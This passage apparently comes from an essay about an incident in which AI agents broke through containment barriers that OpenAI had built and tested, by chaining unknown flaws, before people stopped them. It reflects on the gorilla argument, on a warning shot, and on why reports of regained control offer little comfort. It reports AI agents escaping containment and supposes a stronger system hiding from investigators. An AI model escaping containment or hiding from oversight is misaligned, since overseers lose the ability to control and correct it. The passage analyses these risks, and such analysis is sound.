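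The agents got through barriers that OpenAI had built to contain them and had tested, by combining flaws that nobody had known about. But they also misjudged the scorer and got in each other's way, and nothing suggests that they could have outwitted the people who came to stop them. They were better than people at a particular skill, as an airline's pilots are better than its owner at flying. The gorilla argument concerns a system that is better than people at nearly everything that brings power, and such a system might notice the investigation and hide from it.

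One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it "might be the last one we get". The description seems right, and OpenAI used the same phrase. But saying it might be the last is a forecast about how fast AI systems will improve, which we can't infer from the incident alone.

The fact that people regained control is also no reason for comfort. If people ever lost control completely and for good, there might be no investigation afterward. Every published report would then describe an incident in which people regained control, however dangerous the next system was.
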